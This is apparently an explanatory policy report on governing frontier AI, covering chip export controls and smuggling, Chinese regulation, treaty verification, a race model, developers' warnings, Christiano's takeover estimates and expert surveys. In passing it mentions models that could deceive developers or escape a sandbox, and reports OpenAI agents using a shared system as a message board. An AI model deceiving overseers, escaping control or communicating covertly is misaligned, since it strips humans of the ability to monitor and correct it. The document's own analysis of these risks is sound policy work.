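A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a common technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July, Axios (2026) reported that the White House's top science official had accused one of them, Moonshot AI, of building its Kimi model this way. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an American official says the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with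 Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

### Chips as a lever

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, and only a few companies can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government with power over any of these companies can slow developers it could not otherwise reach. The United States claims authority even over chips made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology.

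The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025, the Commerce Department also began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it relented in July. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much better chip. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, confirmed in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that officials would consider applications case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

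Until November 19, 2026, Chinese companies could generally also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule that changed this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of compute. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence. The rule also abolished the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exporting the weights of some AI models.

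### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started from the cases that prosecutors and journalists had uncovered and allowed for undiscovered ones, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by how much each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

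As with AI incidents, most of the uncertainty about chip smuggling is about what goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks the known cases could be anywhere from 10% to 80% of the total. If the known cases account for 150,000 chips that actually reached China, the true number would be 1.5 million if they are 10% of the total and about 190,000 if they are 80%.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Chinese companies also use many chips that never enter China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

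### The Megaspeed affair

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found servers with the equivalent of only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence that the company's chips were being diverted to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he changed his position on December 1, 2026, in an 11-hour private interview with two House committees. Two days later, he publicly told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) adds that Huang had known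 since 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Senators also asked about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive who, according to American officials, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

The government may share the blame. Anthropic apparently received a private licensing letter from the Commerce Department three days after Fable 5's release, but Nvidia says it never got one about Megaspeed. Senator Tim Scott has demanded a list of all such letters, which should show whether Nvidia did. Officials may have had suspicions that they never formally shared with the seller. If so, the government knew more than the company, when it usually knows less.

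On December 8, prosecutors charged a Chinese executive with financing servers for Megaspeed and helping to ship them to China. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that prosecutors describe him as a fugitive. His case shows how little American law can do to someone outside its reach. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that smugglers looked for new routes after the November rule disrupted the old ones.

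### What the controls have achieved

Despite the smuggling, China is short of chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of that of Colossus 2, though the true number could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 (roughly 3% to 12%).

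China has plenty of electricity, but the main chip at Horinger has about three quarters of an H100's performance, while Nvidia's newer chips have two and a half times as much. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's total output of computing power to be about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

Comparing two sites exaggerates the difference between the countries, because Chinese companies use many smaller sites and rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that these companies have access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute. The two countries are closer in model capability than in compute. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. *Beijing's AI ambitions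 are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could reach nine months. These comparisons use released models, and American developers' unreleased models may be further ahead.

Chip export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, though nobody can say by how much. Beijing has contributed to the chip shortage by pushing data centres to use domestic chips, as Tom's Hardware reports. Enforcement matters a lot if Epoch AI is right that stopping the smuggling earlier would have left China with about a third less compute.

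Export controls can slow a Chinese AI company, but they give American regulators no information about whether it tests its models for deception. A company struggling to catch up may also test its models less.

### China's own rules

China regulates its developers more strictly than the United States does in one respect. It in effect licenses chatbots that could influence public opinion. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers such a chatbot to the Chinese public. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

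The tests mostly cover content. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing intellectual property. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers they sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. A model could pass these tests and still be able to deceive its developer or escape from a sandbox. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), another official document, discusses the loss of human control, but it is guidance rather than law.

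The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China so, like American rules on public release, they don't cover models that a developer uses only internally. They do little about model weights that foreigners download.

China's leaders can act without a specific law, however. In November 2020, regulators halted Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to start. If China's leaders thought a training run was dangerous, they could probably stop it faster than Congress could.

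### International promises

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

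So the two governments with power over nearly all frontier developers have promised nothing. Shared alerts could still be useful. If OpenAI had told other developers in May that its agents were using a shared system as a message board, those developers could have checked their own systems.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot compel them, and his term ends on December 31. The UN Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

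### Two treaties, with and without inspectors

States have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, but their agreements differ greatly in how compliance is checked. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Its inspectors weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They aim to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s.

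Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked only the material it had declared. After this was discovered in 1991, the IAEA sought wider rights to look for undeclared sites. In 1992, its samples showed that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The warning was correct, but it did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

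The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to visit the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would put company secrets at risk without catching cheats.

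The difference comes partly from inspectors and partly from the facilities each weapon requires. Making nuclear bomb material takes large, distinctive plants, while a vaccine factory could grow anthrax. Frontier AI partly resembles both, because training needs a lot of scarce equipment, but the knowledge behind it is easy to hide.

### What inspectors could check

Cottier and Bye show how much outsiders can learn about a data centre without permission. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate that four buildings at Horinger could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They inferred which buildings were running from vapour and moving fans, and which chips were likely inside from Huawei's sales. But their highest estimate of the site's computing capacity is almost four times the lowest, and satellites cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running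 an existing one for customers.

Inspectors on site could count the chips, but they would also need to know what the chips had been used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check the records from a random sample of chips against the developer's account. If one chip in 1,000 had taken part in a secret training run and kept a record of it, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding one. This works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, so it could miss smuggled chips, which are not registered.

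Small training runs would be much harder to find. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 1.4 megawatts, half a percent of the capacity at Horinger, so it would not stand out from the air. At typical efficiency, such a cluster could reach the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, 10^25 calculations, in about ten months.

Better algorithms would make training runs easier to hide. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years. Inspectors could not stop the algorithms from spreading, because researchers can remember them and take them abroad. A treaty based on counting chips could therefore restrain the largest projects for some years, but like any limit on compute, it would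 need regular tightening.

### The race argument

Scott said as he opened the Senate hearing that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). People who share this view argue that if only American developers stop, Chinese ones will take the lead, and the most powerful AI will belong to a government that Americans cannot inspect or vote out. The history of biological weapons gives this argument some support. President Nixon ended the American programme unilaterally in 1969, and the Soviet Union then expanded its own. However, the United States lost little because it still had nuclear weapons.

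The opposing view is that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first loses along with everyone else, so every government has a selfish reason to keep anyone from building one. The United States and China have found a similar common interest before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

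A simple model shows when each view is right. Suppose a country values building a superintelligence first and controlling it at +100, a rival doing so at −50, a superintelligence that nobody controls at −200, and no superintelligence at 0. The winner has a 50% chance of keeping control, and if both countries build, each is equally likely to win. The average results for the first country are:

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
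|---|---|---|
| **Country stops** | 0 | −125 |
| **Country builds** | −50 | −87.5 |

Each country does best by doing what the other does. Verification matters so much because both would stop if each could be sure that the other had. If the winner had a 90% chance of keeping control, building alone would be worth +70, and each country would build regardless of what its rival did. Governments that doubt claim (a) are therefore less likely to keep to a treaty.

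The model assumes that racing does not itself make control less likely. If racing cut the chance of control from 50% to less than a third, stopping would be better even if the rival kept building.

The United States could also slow AI development somewhat without a treaty. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period is shorter than the average lag of Chinese developers. Those developers would also have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. A year-long pause would probably eliminate the American lead unless China joined it.

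## What developers, researchers and the public believe

Whether a government joins the race to build a superintelligence depends partly on how likely its leaders think it is that anyone could control one. They can't test this by experiment, so they have to rely on expert opinion. An opinion deserves more weight when it comes from someone who knows the systems well, has nothing to gain by expressing it and has predicted AI progress accurately before. Few people meet all three conditions. Those who know the unreleased models best, for instance, work for the companies that hope to profit from them.

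### The developers' statements

On November 30, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each called for limits on AI, but they disagreed about how far people can control it.

Amodei is the most optimistic. He writes that "with the right choices" developers and governments can make the risks very small. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But he also wants more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already argued in September that AI was improving too fast for work on preventing the risks to keep up.

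Altman and Brockman are less confident, because they accept that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Constantin quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They want the first limit on capability to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman thinks control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Brockman agree that handing over control would be a "terrible idea", but differ about the risks and safeguards.

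Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, endorsed the statement. He added that human oversight and adaptable safety standards are essential (凤凰网, *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI*, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios the same week that there is "no path forward without regulation". He had said in September that companies should not create things they cannot control (Gao, *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*, 2026).

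Many of these views are about what should happen, and someone can sincerely insist that humans must stay in control without knowing how they could. The UK's AI Security Institute comes closer to addressing how. It says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's judgement is more useful than a politician's or a developer's because it tests frontier models and does not sell any. Still, the lack of proof does not mean the methods will fail.

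### How OpenAI's view has changed

In their 2023 post on superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever wrote that stopping it would be so difficult and risky that "we have to get it right". They treated safety as an unsolved technical problem. Altman and Brockman now accept that solving it might not be enough.

They have become more pessimistic about claim (a), but their latest proposal contains less about enforcement. In 2023, OpenAI suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest AI projects and restrict how companies used the results. It also suggested that developers or governments could limit how much AI capability grows each year. The new post does not specify who would do the checking, although Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards.

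The 2023 post also said it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Three and a half years later, that forecast looks reasonable, which is one reason to take newer warnings from the same people seriously.

### Confession or sales pitch?

A developer that says its product could escape human control may frighten customers and invite regulation. Courts give extra weight to statements that harm the person making them, because people rarely invent such statements. VandeHei and Allen point out that most businesses have fought limits on competition, while AI developers are begging for such limits, and conclude that "maybe we should believe them."

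However, the same warning can be good publicity, since it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. It can also be an attempt to get rules that suit large companies, as Sacks complains. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous and wants regulation, but he does not want the companies to regulate themselves. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, objects that Altman runs one of the companies he is worried about and could slow it down.

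A chief executive who warns about losing control of AI can both fear it and want the publicity. As a rough calculation, suppose that chief executives who really fear losing control would issue a warning 90% of the time, and that those who don't would issue one 45% of the time for the publicity. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the fear was real should be 67% confident after hearing the warning.

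Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what executives believe than their words. OpenAI paused some of its training in September, and Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. If half of worried executives would accept such a delay but only a tenth of unworried ones would, the 67% probability that the executives are sincere rises to 91%. The weak bill that Anthropic circulated in October should lower it again. Even if the executives were certain to be sincere, they could still be wrong.

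The hopeful parts of the statements deserve more suspicion than the alarming ones. Amodei says careful work can make the risks small. Mowshowitz says he "has to take this position" because no other would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models itself, and adds that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. Altman and Brockman's concession is less convenient for a company that wants to build one, although it supports their case for limits that would also bind their rivals.

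### Paul Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano knows both AI developers and government unusually well. He invented a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but gave his forecasts in November as a private citizen.

By an AI takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes this definition from the first of Christiano's three lectures in Toronto. His figures are easy to confuse because they refer to different events and periods:

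| Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence exists that could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One year | 1 in 3 |
| An AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Misaligned AI leaves the listener dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | One year | "Maybe 20 percent" |
| An AI takeover, if developers take no proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% |

The first estimate comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) and the second from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). If a takeover within a year would require an AI of the kind in the first row, the estimates imply that such an AI, if one existed, would have about a 30% chance of taking over that year. So Christiano does not think that losing control is certain even once a system has the power to overthrow a government.

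He also seems to expect the danger to grow. A steady risk of 10% a year would add up to 27% over three years, but EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives an estimate of nearly 50%. To reach 50%, the risk in the second and third years would have to average about 25% a year. The three-year estimate may be higher partly because it assumes developers do nothing to prevent a takeover.

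The press sometimes dropped these conditions. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by saying that the odds of avoiding a takeover "over the next year or so" may be no better than a coin toss. In the lecture Wilkins quotes, Christiano gave those odds for a scenario in which developers build AI as fast and as easily as possible.

Wilkins also objects that Christiano's seat on the board undermines his warning. Christiano's warning could be right even if the seat might make him a hypocrite, and he has criticized developers since joining. He says they should immediately stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

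Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%, but only if they failed for unrelated reasons. Christiano says the hope is that AI systems will work out a better method while progress is at its fastest. That would mean relying on systems that people may not yet know how to align.

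### Surveys of researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers' forecasts, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. They heard from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they invited.

The researchers' answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median respondent said 5%. Other respondents were asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. But the first question covered every way AI could cause such a disaster, including loss of control, so its answer should have been at least as high. Respondents asked about control probably pictured a particular scenario, which made the disaster seem more plausible.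 Researchers were just as inconsistent about timing. They gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

The low response rate may also have biased the results. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, the 38% would correspond to about 23% of everyone invited. The organisers tried to limit this bias by paying respondents and revealing little about the questions beforehand.

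Experts also have a mixed record on AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had also been much less worried than the specialists about extinction. Their mistake about mathematics is a reason to trust them less on the speed of AI progress, but it is weak evidence about whether people could control the resulting systems.

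These forecasts are now old, and many of the forecasters have probably changed their minds. Two surveys from 2025 are more useful for understanding why researchers disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek things like resources and survival. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. This might mean that the arguments persuade people who study them, or that people who are already worried are the ones who study them.

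The other survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, drew 475 responses, mostly from academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Around 70% opposed halting AGI research until people had a way to control such systems fully. That position is easier to accept for researchers who also think AGI is far away.

The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 forecasters who were worried about AI risk debate 11 who were sceptical of it for eight weeks. The two groups ended almost as far apart as they had begun. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that destroyed humanity or its prospects by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at about 40% and 30%. Much of their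 disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous.

### Those who reject the premise

Some prominent researchers think the question is misconceived. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, has dismissed fears of extinction from AI as nonsense. In 2024, he said researchers should have at least a hint of how to build something smarter than a house cat before worrying about controlling systems smarter than people. He was arguing that language models understand little about the physical world. His comparison is harder to defend now that AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, though proving theorems does not require understanding the physical world.

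LeCun would address the control problem by building AI that can act only by pursuing goals people have given it, within fixed limits. This assumes that designers could write those goals and limits correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor instead reject the premise of the control problem, questioning whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the comparison with a cat, and Meta opposed strict regulation of the open-weight models it published. Campaigners who predict disaster depend on donors who share their fears. LeCun and Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of disaster, disagree even though both have studied AI for decades, so expertise alone does not settle claim (a).

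### What the public wants

Most people have never used an unreleased model or read a paper on alignment, so polls are very weak evidence about whether humans could control a superintelligence. They are better evidence of how much the public wants regulation.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Those answers cover a wide range of opinion, because someone who puts the risk at 1% might reasonably be somewhat concerned. People who say AI is developing too fast may also be thinking about their jobs.

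A few pollsters have asked more directly about control. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute is a campaign group with an obvious interest in that result, and few people would say they want something uncontrollable. Gallup asked a fairer question that year, because it mentioned a trade-off, and found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

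In a survey the Pew Research Center ran in 2024 and published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If this survey and the poll in which 80% wanted rules describe the same public, at least 42% of Americans want rules but have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (80 + 62 − 100). Many don't see companies as a trustworthy alternative either, since 59% had little or no confidence in them to develop AI responsibly.

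People's trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively varies widely. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 89% of respondents in India had this trust, compared with 22% in Greece. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. The question did not mention superintelligence, and many respondents were probably thinking of false information or lost jobs.

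Pew's 2024 survey also covered more than a thousand American AI experts, and 53% of them had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. They know more than the public about what a regulator would have to understand, though most are not experts on regulation. Their doubts are a reason for caution about claim (c), but regulators' record is much better evidence of what regulators can do.
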